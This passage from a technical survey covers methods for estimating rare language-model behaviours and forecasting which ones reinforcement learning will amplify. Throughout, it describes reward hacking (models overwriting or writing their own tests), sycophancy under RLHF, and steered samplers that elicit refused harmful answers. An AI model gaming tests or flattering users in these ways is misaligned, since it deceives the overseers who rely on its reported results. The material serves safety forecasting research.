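A statement about an unseen behaviour should give the number of outputs, the detection method and the largest reward advantage assumed. For the test-overwriting trick, it might read: "A text search found no writes to the test file in 10,000 outputs. At 95% confidence, the average base rate on these prompts is below 3 in 10,000. If overwriting earns at most 1 point more than other outputs, it could still make up half of the ideal policy's outputs at t = 8.1. We make no forecast at stronger tilts." A predicted rate of 0% with a standard error of zero would describe the same pool, but readers would take it as evidence that the behaviour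 will not emerge.

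## Ways to reach outputs the base model rarely gives

A pool needs about 300,000 base-model outputs to have a 95% chance of containing a behaviour with a base rate of 1 in 100,000. One can learn about such a behaviour with less compute by sampling from a different model and correcting the weights, approaching the tilted distribution in stages, or estimating the base rate from outputs that don't show the behaviour.

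### Sampling from a different model

Suppose the outputs come from a sampler with distribution g(y). This could be the base model with an extra instruction in its prompt, with the opening of its answer already written (a prefill), or after some light training. Each weight then needs the usual correction for a different sampler:

w(y) = exp(t × r(y)) × p(y) / g(y)

Here p(y) is the base model's probability of y given the original prompt, so one has to score the finished text again without the extra instruction.

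Suppose the coding model overwrites its tests once in 100,000 outputs, and a sampler does so 10% of the time but otherwise keeps the base model's proportions. The ratio p/g is then 0.0001 for an overwrite and 1.11 for any other output. A sample of 1,000 contains about 100 overwrites, each with a weight of about 48,500 at t = 20. This gives overwrites an estimated share of 99.98% of the tilted distribution, which is correct, whereas a pool of 1,000 base outputs usually gives an estimate of 0%.

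The same sample estimates the base rate with a standard error of about 9.5% of its value. Direct sampling would take 11 million outputs to match that precision.

A preview can tolerate much larger errors than that. If a behaviour has reward advantage Δ, a tenfold error in its estimated base rate shifts the tilt at which it reaches a given share by only 2.3/Δ. Overwriting reaches half of the tilted distribution at t = 11.5, and a base-rate estimate ten times too high or too low would move that point to 9.2 or 13.8, respectively.

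Real samplers do not keep the base model's proportions. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, work out what this costs. If the behaviour has base rate a and the sampler produces it at rate h, the variance of the estimated base rate from n outputs is

(a²/n) × [ (1 − h)/h + χ²/h ]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the base model from the sampler, with both restricted to outputs that show the behaviour. It is zero only if the sampler keeps the relative frequencies of the different ways of doing it.

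Suppose the base model overwrites tests with two commands equally often, but 99.9% of the sampler's overwrites use the first. About 90% of samples of 1,000 outputs will not include the second command, and the resulting estimate of how often the base model overwrites tests will be about half the true value. All the overwrites in such a sample have the same weight, so the error can't be detected from the weights. Most of the other 10% contain one use of the second command, and its large weight makes the estimate more than five times the true value.

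### Long outputs and the cap from mixing

The ratio p(y)/g(y) is a product with one factor per token. If the logarithm of each factor varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the logarithm of the product has a variance of 1 after 100 tokens and 10 after 1,000. If that logarithm is roughly normal, the second-moment ratio M is e¹, or about 2.7, at 100 tokens and e¹⁰, or about 22,000, at 1,000. A sampler that works well for a paragraph can therefore be useless for a long solution, even though it differs from the base model no more per token.

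A prefill avoids this problem. If every sampled output starts with a fixed opening and the base model writes the rest, p/g equals the base probability of that opening for every output. Suppose the opening has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and 0.5% of the outputs that start with it overwrite the tests. The base rate of overwriting is then at least 5 in a million, and it may be higher because overwrites can also follow other openings.

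Another remedy is to include some base-model outputs. Draw each output from the base model with probability α and from the sampler otherwise. The combined distribution is

α p(y) + (1 − α) g(y)

which is at least α p(y), so dividing p(y) by it gives at most 1/α. With an even mixture, the ratio never exceeds 2. It also follows that M for the full weights is at most 1/α times its value for base samples alone. By that measure, an even mixture never needs more than twice as many outputs as the base model would, and it may need far fewer. The price is that both models have to score every output. The cap also does nothing to find behaviours that both of them rarely produce.

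The mixing has to be between whole outputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead mix the two models' probabilities at each token. This caps each token's factor at 1/α, but the product over T tokens only at (1/α)ᵀ, which is about 10³⁰ for α = 0.5 and 100 tokens. They also let the base model take over after a chosen number of tokens, so all later factors equal 1. With the same α, a switch after ten tokens would lower the cap to 1,024.

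### Steered and trained samplers

Angell and colleagues build their sampler with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations during generation. The vector is the difference between the average activations on unsafe and safe examples. They use a tenth of the prompts to choose the steering strength, the mixing and the switching point.

The tests used 313 harmful requests and five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74%. The steered sampler matched the rates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and could estimate rates around 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs. For much rarer behaviours, 10,000 direct samples are too few to check the estimates.

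Yang and colleagues train their sampler by adding a small set of trainable weights to the base model. They adjust these weights to increase a stand-in score for the behaviour, minus a penalty on the KL divergence from the base model at each token. The stand-in score has to give a useful signal before the behaviour occurs. For the event "this word appears somewhere in the text", they use the word's log-probability averaged over all positions. The penalty becomes stronger when the effective sample size falls below a target.

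The events tested have base rates as low as 1 in a billion. For 50-token GPT-2 Small texts and events with base rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the trained sampler needed about 1,100 outputs to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten in 95% of runs, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. Training took another 38,400 outputs per event, but even including training, the method used more than 800 times less compute than direct sampling.

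The advantage was smaller for more complicated events. When three given words had to appear in any order, the largest saving in compute was 11-fold, counting training. When three words had to appear in a set order, an event with a base rate of 0.26%, training made the method use about 60 times as much compute as direct sampling. The texts were at most 50 tokens long, so these results don't show that the weights would stay stable over a long coding solution.

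### A ladder of tilts

The ideal sampler for a preview is the tilted distribution itself, because then every weight equals Z. Tempering approaches this distribution through a series of weaker tilts. Going from tilt t to t + δ requires weights of only exp(δ × r), and their average over outputs at tilt t is Z(t + δ)/Z(t). Multiplying the averages from every step gives the final Z.

For a normally distributed reward with unit variance, a step of size δ has M = exp(δ²), whatever the starting tilt. Reaching t = 4 in four steps of size 1 gives M = 2.7 at each step, whereas a single jump gives M = 8.9 million.

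Reweighting and copying the original pool at each step would add no new outputs, so the method also has to change the texts. One way is to cut an output at a random token, let the base model rewrite the rest, and accept the new version with probability

min( 1, exp( t × [ r(new) − r(old) ] ) )

For outputs of equal length, repeating this move eventually produces samples from the tilted distribution. This method is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, and each attempted move requires generating and scoring a new text.

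The ladder helps when moderately good outputs lead to better ones. If every output without the test-overwriting trick scores 0, no moderately good outputs lead to the trick. No tilt then favors one ordinary output over another, and the chain moves among them at random until a rewrite happens to contain the trick.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses Markov chains to sample texts from tilted distributions and tests this mainly on readability scores. Yang and colleagues applied this method to their word events, with 1.38 times the computing budget they gave their own method. It accurately estimated the probabilities of moderately rare events but found no instances of events with a base rate below about 10⁻⁵.

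### Resampling partial outputs

Sequential Monte Carlo reallocates sampling among outputs that are still incomplete. In the earlier example, 1% of the coding model's outputs open the test file, or about ten in a batch of 1,000, and 0.1% of those overwrite it. If we pause once those ten have opened the file, then sample 500 continuations from them and 500 from the rest, the expected number of overwrites rises from 0.01 to 0.5. Each continuation from an opened file has a weight of 0.01/500, so the estimated base rate is still right on average. However, the 500 continuations share only ten beginnings, so they contain less information than 500 independent outputs.

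In Zhao and colleagues' version, a learned "twist function" ψ scores how promising each partial output is. The algorithm keeps K partial outputs and repeats three steps.

1. Extend each one by a token.
2. Weight it by its new value of ψ divided by its old one, and by the token's p/g if a different sampler chose the token.
3. Draw K partial outputs with replacement in proportion to these weights, so that promising ones multiply and others disappear.

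At the last token, exp(t × r) replaces ψ. The product of each step's average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z for any positive ψ, but a poor ψ makes it very noisy. The best ψ is the average of exp(t × r) over all the ways the base model might finish the text. Calculating that average takes too much computation, so Zhao and colleagues train a network to approximate it.

The network needs successful examples, which are scarce when the tilt is strong. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) measured this scarcity in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, using a small story-writing model and the logarithm of a toxicity classifier's probability as the reward. Rejection sampling accepted 0.99% of the model's stories at a tilt of 1 and 0.06% at a tilt of 10.

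One remedy is to generate stories with the twisted sampler, fine-tune the base model on them, and train a new twist function for the refined model. The weights still include the original model's probabilities, so the target stays the same. The KL divergence of the target from the sampler fell from 7.97 nats to 7.03 after the first round, and only to 7.02 after the second.

Even the refined value looks poor next to the rejection results. An acceptance rate of 0.06% and an average toxicity of 0.91 among the accepted stories imply that the target is at most about 6.5 nats from the original model. By this measure, the original model covers the target better than any of the three samplers. The refined samplers still produce far more toxic stories once resampling is included, so a sampler can get better at producing high-reward outputs while missing many kinds of them.

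Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid training. They sort partial outputs into groups, give each group about the same number of continuations, and preserve each group's total weight. The estimate is unbiased no matter how they form the groups. They group outputs by the model's internal activations early in generation and by the reward later.

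For a toxic-story event with a base rate of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, the best grouping was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by reward alone was less than half as efficient, and random grouping less than a fifth. Even with the best grouping, estimates from single runs of 14,336 outputs had a standard deviation larger than the rate. The paper also ranks methods by how close their average estimates are to the reference rate, but that rate is based on about 13 occurrences and is uncertain by roughly 28%.

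Their most useful result for previews comes from changing the definition of the event. They ran each method on stories above a toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples.

| Method | Estimated rate, original threshold | Estimated rate, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling (reference) | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 28.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 11.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
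| Steered sampler of Angell and colleagues | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then reward | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 28.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The two specialised samplers had concentrated on the original event and rarely produced the milder stories that the new definition added. Unlike a pool of base outputs, a specialised sample may need replacing whenever the reward or the label changes.

### Searching with noise inside the model

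Adaptive importance sampling uses each round of samples to improve the sampler for the next. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, apply it to the pre-logits, the vectors that a model's last layer turns into token scores. They add random normal noise to the pre-logit at each position and pick the highest-scoring token. They then score the finished responses and move the centre of the noise, u, to the weighted average of the noise vectors v. With noise variance σ², the weight of a response is proportional to

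exp( t × r − (1/σ²) Σ u·v )

where the sum runs over token positions. The second term is the p/g correction, here for the noise instead of the text.

Kanai and colleagues compared their method, run as 32 rounds of 32 responses, with ordinary best-of-1,024 in 12 combinations of dataset, model and reward model. Their method had a higher average reward in all 12, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. Each round took about 1% longer than generating 32 responses directly, but the rounds have to run one after another.

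This method finds high-reward outputs but does not estimate how common they are. The weights target a tilted distribution over noise, which starts from the model's top-scoring tokens under random noise rather than from its ordinary sampling distribution. In practice, Kanai and colleagues also weaken the correction term and return only the best response. For a preview, the responses it finds can suggest behaviours to look for.

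### Estimating a rate without seeing the behaviour

If a behaviour depends on one recognisable token, its rate can be estimated even from outputs that never contain that token. Yang and colleagues use this method to get reference values for their word events. For each base-model output, they add up the word's probability at every position up to its first appearance. The average of this sum is exactly the chance that the word appears.

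Suppose an overwrite always starts with a particular command. In 1,000 outputs, about ten open the test file, and at that point the model gives the command a probability of 0.1%. These probabilities sum to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of about a third of that. This doesn't work for most behaviours because they can begin in too many ways.

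Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, brought the general problem to language models and called it low probability estimation. The randomness came from the input. They drew random token sequences and asked how often a given token was the model's top choice for the next one. They tested models with one, two and four layers on eight input distributions. They picked target tokens whose rates, measured with 4.3 billion samples, were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, then gave each method 65,536 model calls to estimate those rates.

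Two of the methods search for inputs that trigger the target token, then use importance sampling to correct for that search. The other two extrapolate from ordinary inputs. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones.

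Both search methods beat both extrapolation methods, and fitting a normal curve did barely better than guessing a constant. Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation where search is infeasible. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the hash as random would immediately give the right probability.

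Parulekar and Liu (2026) re-evaluated these methods in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and got a different ranking. Wu and Hilton had rescaled every method's estimates using the known true rates, because search methods often returned exactly zero, where the original error measure is undefined. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those rates in practice. They scored the raw estimates on the same range of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, with an error measure that stays finite at zero.

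The search methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method overestimated, especially for those tokens. Parulekar and Liu added a staged method that works on the activations. It raises a threshold on the target token's score in steps and multiplies together the fractions of samples that pass each step. If one in ten pass at each of nine steps, the estimate is 10⁻⁹. When errors in both directions counted about equally, this method was the best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied for best on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method did best because it tends to overestimate. The staged method samples from a curve fitted to the activations, so its accuracy depends on how well that curve fits.

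All of these experiments predict a single token from a small model. Extrapolating the reward distribution of whole outputs is easier. A normal curve fitted to the upper tail estimates the expected reward at a strong tilt, but it doesn't show whether the high-reward outputs are better solutions or exploits.

### Extrapolating to prompts outside the sample

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from an evaluation set of prompts to a much larger set. It measures how likely each evaluated prompt is to produce a behaviour, fits the upper tail of those probabilities, and forecasts how many prompts in the larger set will exceed a threshold probability. The forecasts worked even when no evaluated prompt had exceeded the threshold, but they depended heavily on the choice of curve. A log-normal fit moderately underestimated the extreme probabilities and so severely underestimated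 how often prompts would exceed the threshold.

A behaviour with reward advantage Δ makes up more than half of a prompt's tilted distribution when its base rate exceeds 1/(1 + exp(tΔ)), which is 4.5 in 100,000 at t = 10 and Δ = 1. The share of prompts where the base rate exceeds this threshold is the share on which the ideal policy would mostly show the behaviour.

The evaluation set must resemble the training prompts, because small changes in wording can greatly change how likely an output is. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes roughly once in a million attempts, and to a paraphrase of it 19% of the time. When they split 7,725 paraphrased requests at random, the estimates for 30% of them accurately predicted the worst cases among the rest.

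### Behaviours that nobody has described

Most of these methods need a description of the behaviour in advance. Steering needs examples of it, a trained sampler needs a stand-in score, and the token method needs the token. A sampler trained to produce outputs that edit test files would probably miss the copied test answers that Khalifa and colleagues saw on HumanEval.

A search guided only by the reward needs no description of the exploit, and either cheat would count as a success. But the search is unlikely to find an exploit if no intermediate step towards it earns extra reward, and someone still has to read the high-scoring outputs to recognise it. The two approaches can be used in sequence, where the search finds examples and a specialised sampler then estimates how common they are. The estimate will still omit any exploit that no one suspects and no search finds, however many outputs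 the sampler produces.

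## Predictions compared with policies that were trained

Training may not end at the tilted distribution, so the only way to test a preview is to make a prediction, train, and compare.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues probably came closest to a direct test. Their 16-sample forecasts included an unrewarded change in length, but their trained policies responded less than 1/β implies. Other studies compare a trained policy with best-of-n, which reweighting a pool becomes when the tilt is strong. The rest predict the results of training from different information, such as earlier policies or smaller runs, so their successes are not evidence for reweighting.

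### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning on one reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) began this comparison in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels. They optimised a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded both the proxy score and the six-billion-parameter model's "gold" score. Neither method had access to the gold score, so it can be treated as a behaviour that the proxy does not directly measure.

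Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score followed

best-of-n: d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

where the constants a and b differ between the methods. In both cases the gold score first rises and then falls as the policy exploits the proxy's mistakes. But PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to ruin it.

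The tilted distribution has the lowest KL divergence of any policy with the same average reward, so a run that needs much more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score cannot have ended at a tilted distribution. Choosing a tilt to match that run's KL divergence would make the tilt too strong. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare how far different methods have optimised. Some changes to a policy are unrelated to the reward and add divergence without raising either score.

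PPO and best-of-n look much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. PPO at first needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but it eventually peaked at a higher gold score. A best-of-n preview matched on proxy score would have overestimated PPO's gold score early in training and underestimated its peak.

Gao and colleagues also made a true advance prediction, but for best-of-n sampling rather than a trained policy. They chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, and extrapolations from small divergences underestimated it for both best-of-n and trained policies.

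Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy score at a given divergence, as expected if the penalty moves the policy closer to a tilted distribution. The gold score at that divergence did not measurably improve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but both were fitted to finished runs rather than used to forecast results.

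### Sycophancy under selection and under training

A more specific side effect is sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, cite earlier work in which sycophantic feedback increased under both RLHF and best-of-n. In their own test, they asked the language model OpenChat-3.5 to comment on 300 poems. The user claimed to like the poem in some prompts, claimed to dislike it in others, and gave no opinion in the rest. They measured how much more often the comments became more positive when the user claimed to like the poem than when the user claimed to dislike it.

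Choosing the best of up to 32 responses (best-of-n) made the comments more sycophantic with the reward model UltraRM and less sycophantic with Starling-RM. But Starling-LM, a model based on OpenChat-3.5 and trained with Starling-RM, was marginally more sycophantic, so best-of-n would have predicted the wrong direction. This is weak evidence of a general problem, because the increase was small and comes from one trained model.

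Selection and tilting can disagree about direction even without noise or imperfect training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the change in a behaviour f under each. In the notation used here, with u for an output's reward quantile,

tilt: Cov( f, exp(t × r) ) / Z

best-of-n: n × Cov( f, uⁿ⁻¹ )

Both covariances are over base-model outputs. The first depends on how large the rewards are, and the second only on their order.

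Suppose half of the outputs are sycophantic. A tenth of those have reward 5 and the rest have reward 0, while every honest output has reward 1. Best-of-2 lowers sycophancy from 50% to 30%, and best-of-4 lowers it to 23%. Best-of-16 raises it to 56%, because most groups of 16 contain at least one of the high-scoring outputs. The tilted distribution at t = 1 is already 85% sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that a few sycophantic outputs with very high rewards can reverse the direction in which sycophancy changes as the tilt grows.

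### PoEM: combining policies trained on other rewards

PoEM, the method of Hamidieh and colleagues, starts from the formula for the tilted distribution but does not reweight base samples. Suppose a new reward is a weighted sum, α₁r₁ + α₂r₂, of two rewards for which trained policies q₁ and q₂ already exist. If both policies reached their ideal optimum with the same β, the optimum for the new reward is proportional to

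p(y) × [ q₁(y)/p(y) ]^α₁ × [ q₂(y)/p(y) ]^α₂

because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. To generate text, PoEM applies this formula to the probabilities of each next token, which only approximates the formula for whole responses. If nobody knows the weights α, PoEM estimates them by scoring sampled responses with the new reward and running a regression. In one test, about 100 prompts with four responses each gave nearly the same weights as the full set of 323 prompts.

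In their mathematics experiment, Hamidieh and colleagues trained one small Qwen model to give correct answers and another to give short ones. They used PoEM with this pair to predict the results of training on three mixtures of the two rewards, and trained a policy on each mixture for comparison. PoEM's predictions were within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policies' accuracy and within 15 tokens of their average length. The better of the two original policies was off by up to 10 points or 88 tokens. However, the experiment used the known mixture weights instead of fitting them. Accuracy and length were also both part of the reward, so the experiment did not test whether PoEM predicts unrewarded side effects.

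A second training run with a different random seed shows how much error is unavoidable. On nine mixtures of simple text rewards, such as readability and formality, PoEM with known weights had the same median error in reward as a second run, though the second run was closer on six of the nine. PoEM did better when it used policies trained on five smaller reward models to predict a policy trained on an eight-billion-parameter reward model from the same family. Its prediction was closer to the target policy than a second run was on 325 of 347 prompts.

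These experiments used best-of-16 as a baseline, so they also give some evidence about selecting from base samples. When the existing policies came from unrelated reward models, PoEM recovered 60% of the reward gained by training on the large reward model, and best-of-16 recovered 70%. Across ten varied reward models, each held out in turn, the medians were 56% for PoEM and 60% for best-of-16. Selecting from 16 samples therefore captured much of the gain in reward but fell well short of training. The comparison is inexact because the trained policies always chose the most likely next token, and it covers only reward.

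A prediction can match a trained policy's reward without matching its behaviour. For policies trained offline with direct preference optimisation, PoEM recovered most of the reward gain, but it was closer to the trained policy than the base model was on only 13 of 32 mixtures. For policies trained with GRPO, it was closer on all 32.

Hamidieh and colleagues compared the token-by-token version of PoEM with the exact formula for whole responses. For three mixtures at two strengths each, they sampled 64 responses per prompt and reweighted them towards the exact formula. The effective sample size ranged from 11% to 53% of the samples. In all six settings, the exact formula was further from the trained policy than the token-by-token version, so decoding was not the main source of error. The existing policies or the newly trained one had probably not reached the optimum that the formula assumes.

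### When PoEM's predictions fail

PoEM has a warning score, coverage, that is available before any text is generated. It is the share of variation in the new reward that the existing policies' log-probability changes can explain, measured on responses left out of the fit. Hamidieh and colleagues made 50 predictions for held-out rewards. They counted a prediction as a failure if it recovered less than half of the reward gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the base model was. Of the 23 predictions with high coverage, 3 failed, compared with 15 of the 27 with low coverage.

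The usual coverage threshold of 0.3 does not transfer between sets of policies. In one set of four reward models, coverage was below 0.12 for every held-out reward, yet PoEM recovered between 56% and 83% of the gain. In another set, no coverage score reached 0.3, so the researchers divided the predictions at the median. Coverage is more useful for ranking predictions within a set than for accepting or rejecting them at a fixed threshold.

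Coverage has the same limitation as the checks on a reweighted pool. Hamidieh and colleagues point out that a rare exploit missing from the calibration responses can dominate the true optimum without changing the score. They have not tested whether PoEM predicts unintended effects.

### SimHack: simulating the training run

Deng and colleagues simulate training with SimHack to predict when hacking will become common. For each prompt, SimHack stores the probability that an output is correct, a hack or something else. Each simulated step has three parts.

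1. Draw a batch of outcomes from these probabilities, using the planned prompts and number of rollouts.
2. Compare each outcome's reward with the others for the same prompt, as GRPO does.
3. Update the probabilities for all prompts, including prompts outside the batch.

The update rules are fitted to real training runs. Repeating the simulation gives a range of dates for the onset of hacking, defined as the point when hacks make up half of all outputs.

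In the main test, the model could earn full reward by writing its own test function. Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, then predicted the onset of this behavior in a four-billion-parameter version under eight training recipes. The recipes differed in prompt order, learning rate and number of rollouts. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85.

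The researchers also predicted each recipe's onset from five real runs of that recipe. This gave an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67, which shows how much the onset varies between seeds. For one recipe, both methods had an error of exactly zero, probably because no run reached the onset and they assigned the final step to all of them. Excluding that recipe raises the average errors to 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five real runs.

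In a more practical test, Deng and colleagues used the predictions to choose the order of the training prompts. They simulated many orderings, picked four promising ones and trained on them. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than under four ordinary orderings. Across all eight orderings, the rank correlation between simulated and real onset was 0.79.

Successful hacks and correct solutions earn the same reward here, as in the number puzzles of Khalifa and colleagues, so no reward tilt can change the ratio of hacks to correct solutions on a given prompt. The reference runs show how training shifts that ratio.

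The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, nearly as much as three runs of the larger model at 49 each, so the method saves compute when it is used to compare many recipes. It also needs a lot of data. To measure the starting probabilities, Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 outputs for each of 992 problems, about a million in total. SimHack also requires a detector for the hack. If a behaviour never appears in the initial outputs, the simulator assigns it a small positive probability, and the predicted timing then depends partly on that arbitrary value.

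### Forecasts from success rates before training

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* uses the expected number of groups with a success, the count described earlier, to forecast whether training will discover a rare action. In 400 runs of small models on synthetic puzzles, an expected count of about 10 corresponded to a 10% chance of learning the action, 35 to a 50% chance, and 80 to a 90% chance.

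One version of the action was so rare that no run learned it with the normal budget. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it, and the formula gives 15.1. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers fitted the formula to all 400 runs, apparently including these 20. The formula also underestimated how often runs learned the action when training repeated problems many times. When each problem appeared 32 or 64 times, the formula gave about 6 successes in 10, but all 10 runs succeeded.

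The same total number of attempts can give very different results depending on how training groups them. With 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4 learned the action, but only 1 of 10 runs with groups of 256 did. The tilted distribution does not depend on group size, so it would be the same for both. The experiment also had an advantage over ordinary sampling, because the researchers could calculate the probability of the rare action directly at each decision, whereas a sampled pool would often contain no examples of it.

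*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) uses a coarser predictor. It applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved during a model's pre-training and compared their pass@k before and after. Checkpoints that scored higher before reinforcement learning generally scored higher afterwards, so the initial score predicts their ranking but not the size of the gain. Some of this agreement is expected, because stronger checkpoints would stay ahead even if training helped them all equally.

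### EleutherAI: a poor estimate with a useful trend

The research organisation EleutherAI looked for signs of reward hacking early in training, before the hacks were common enough to sample easily. It trained by supervised fine-tuning on examples of exploits, which took less compute and was more predictable than reinforcement learning. It used importance sampling, but the weights only correct for sampling from a different distribution and do not tilt by reward, so this does not test reward reweighting.

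The experiment used coding problems whose automatic checkers had known flaws. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model under study, GPT-OSS-20b, on exploits with no reasoning attached. They then let the copy reason about each problem and prefilled the original model with the opening words of that reasoning. They weighted each exploit that followed by the usual ratio p/g, where p and g are the probabilities of the opening under the original model and the copy, respectively.

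| Training checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The first estimate is too low by a factor of about 100,000. The last is above 100%, which can happen because the method averages unnormalised weights, and a few large ones can dominate the average.

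The early estimates were low because the sampler produced the wrong kind of exploit. Its openings led the model to think about cheating from the start, but at checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploits that the model produced without help looked accidental, coming from reasoning with no words such as "exploit" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44 that share had fallen to 17%, so the sampler's deliberate exploits were more typical. The sampler that almost always used one overwrite command failed in the same way.

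The trend in the estimates was more informative. For each type of exploit, the researchers fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever exceed 10%. Six of the 16 cases crossed that level. When the fit included checkpoints up to about the twelfth, those six all had steeper slopes than any of the other ten. Predictions based on openings written by a separate language model were no better than chance.

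EleutherAI considers this task too easy to be conclusive. Most of the ten negative cases came from models with no training on exploits, and only two came from the exploit-trained model. Only 12 of the 60 possible pairs of a positive and a negative case include either of those two. The predictions mainly distinguished a model learning to exploit from models learning something else.

### A rate, a ranking or a trend

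The table lists the main comparisons by the kind of forecast they tested.

| Study | Does it test reweighted or selected base samples? | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Best-of-n only | Gold score at a given proxy score | Similar curves, but training peaked higher |
| Papadatos and Freedman | Best-of-n only | Direction of sycophancy | Wrong for Starling-RM |
| Hamidieh and colleagues | Only in the best-of-16 baseline | Reward and behaviour rates | Mathematics accuracy within 1.3 points |
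| Deng and colleagues | No | Timing and ranking | 11.3% error, rank correlation 0.85 |
| *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* | No | Chance of learning an action | 15 of 20 runs, 15.1 from the formula |
| EleutherAI | No | Rate and trend | Rate far too low, trend separated all cases |

The accurate predictions of rates and timing used information from real training. PoEM used policies trained with the same recipe, and SimHack used ten reference runs. A pool of base samples contains no such information, so the accuracy of rates predicted from it depends on choosing the right tilt and on training reaching that tilted distribution.

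A method can rank candidate rewards correctly even when its predicted rates are wrong, for example if it predicts half the true change for every reward. The ranking is then enough to choose which reward to try first, but not to decide whether 2% or 20% of the trained model's outputs will be hacks. The ranking can still be wrong if the errors differ between rewards, for example because one reward has an exploit that never appeared in the pool.

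A trend has a similar advantage, since multiplying every estimate by the same factor does not change the slope of the logarithm. In EleutherAI's data, however, the error factor was far from constant. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 while the true rate rose by 50%. A trend also can't be measured until training has started, so it is better suited to monitoring than to choosing a reward in advance.

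### What a fair test requires

To test reweighting directly, researchers would sample the base model, fix the tilt and the predicted rate of each behaviour, train the model, and then measure the same behaviours. If they choose the tilt after seeing the trained policy's reward or KL divergence, the test can still show whether other behaviours match the predictions, but not that the researchers could have predicted the outcome.

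The test also has to separate sampling error from the effects of training, because the two can cancel. In the earlier two-outcome example, the true tilted rate is 69%, but pools of ten predict 49% on average. If training stopped early at a rate of 50%, the average prediction would be within one point of the trained policy despite being 20 points below the true tilted rate. A much larger pool for the same prompts would reveal this error. Smaller pools drawn from it would show how the estimate changes with pool size, and any remaining difference between the largest pool's estimate and the trained policy would come mainly from training.

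It would help to train two policies, one under conditions close to the theory (an unscaled reward, a known KL coefficient and enough steps to converge) and one with an ordinary recipe. If the preview matched only the first, the formula would be sound but of limited practical use.

Each recipe needs several seeds, since an eight-point prediction error means little if two runs of the same recipe differ by ten. The preview should also beat simple alternatives: predicting no change from the base rate, using plain best-of-n, and assuming that the new policy will resemble one trained earlier on a similar reward. The comparison should include results for individual prompts, because an average would hide cases like Yang's two competition problems, which had the same success rate before training and opposite outcomes afterwards.

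The behaviours have to include some that the reward does not measure, and some that could have emerged but did not. Those negative cases should come from runs with the same tasks and loopholes as the positive ones, which EleutherAI's comparison lacked. The number of behaviours also matters. If the preview predicts only whether each of 20 independent behaviours will become more or less common, coin flips would get at least 15 right about 2% of the time, but a score of 12 or 13 would be weak evidence that the preview works.

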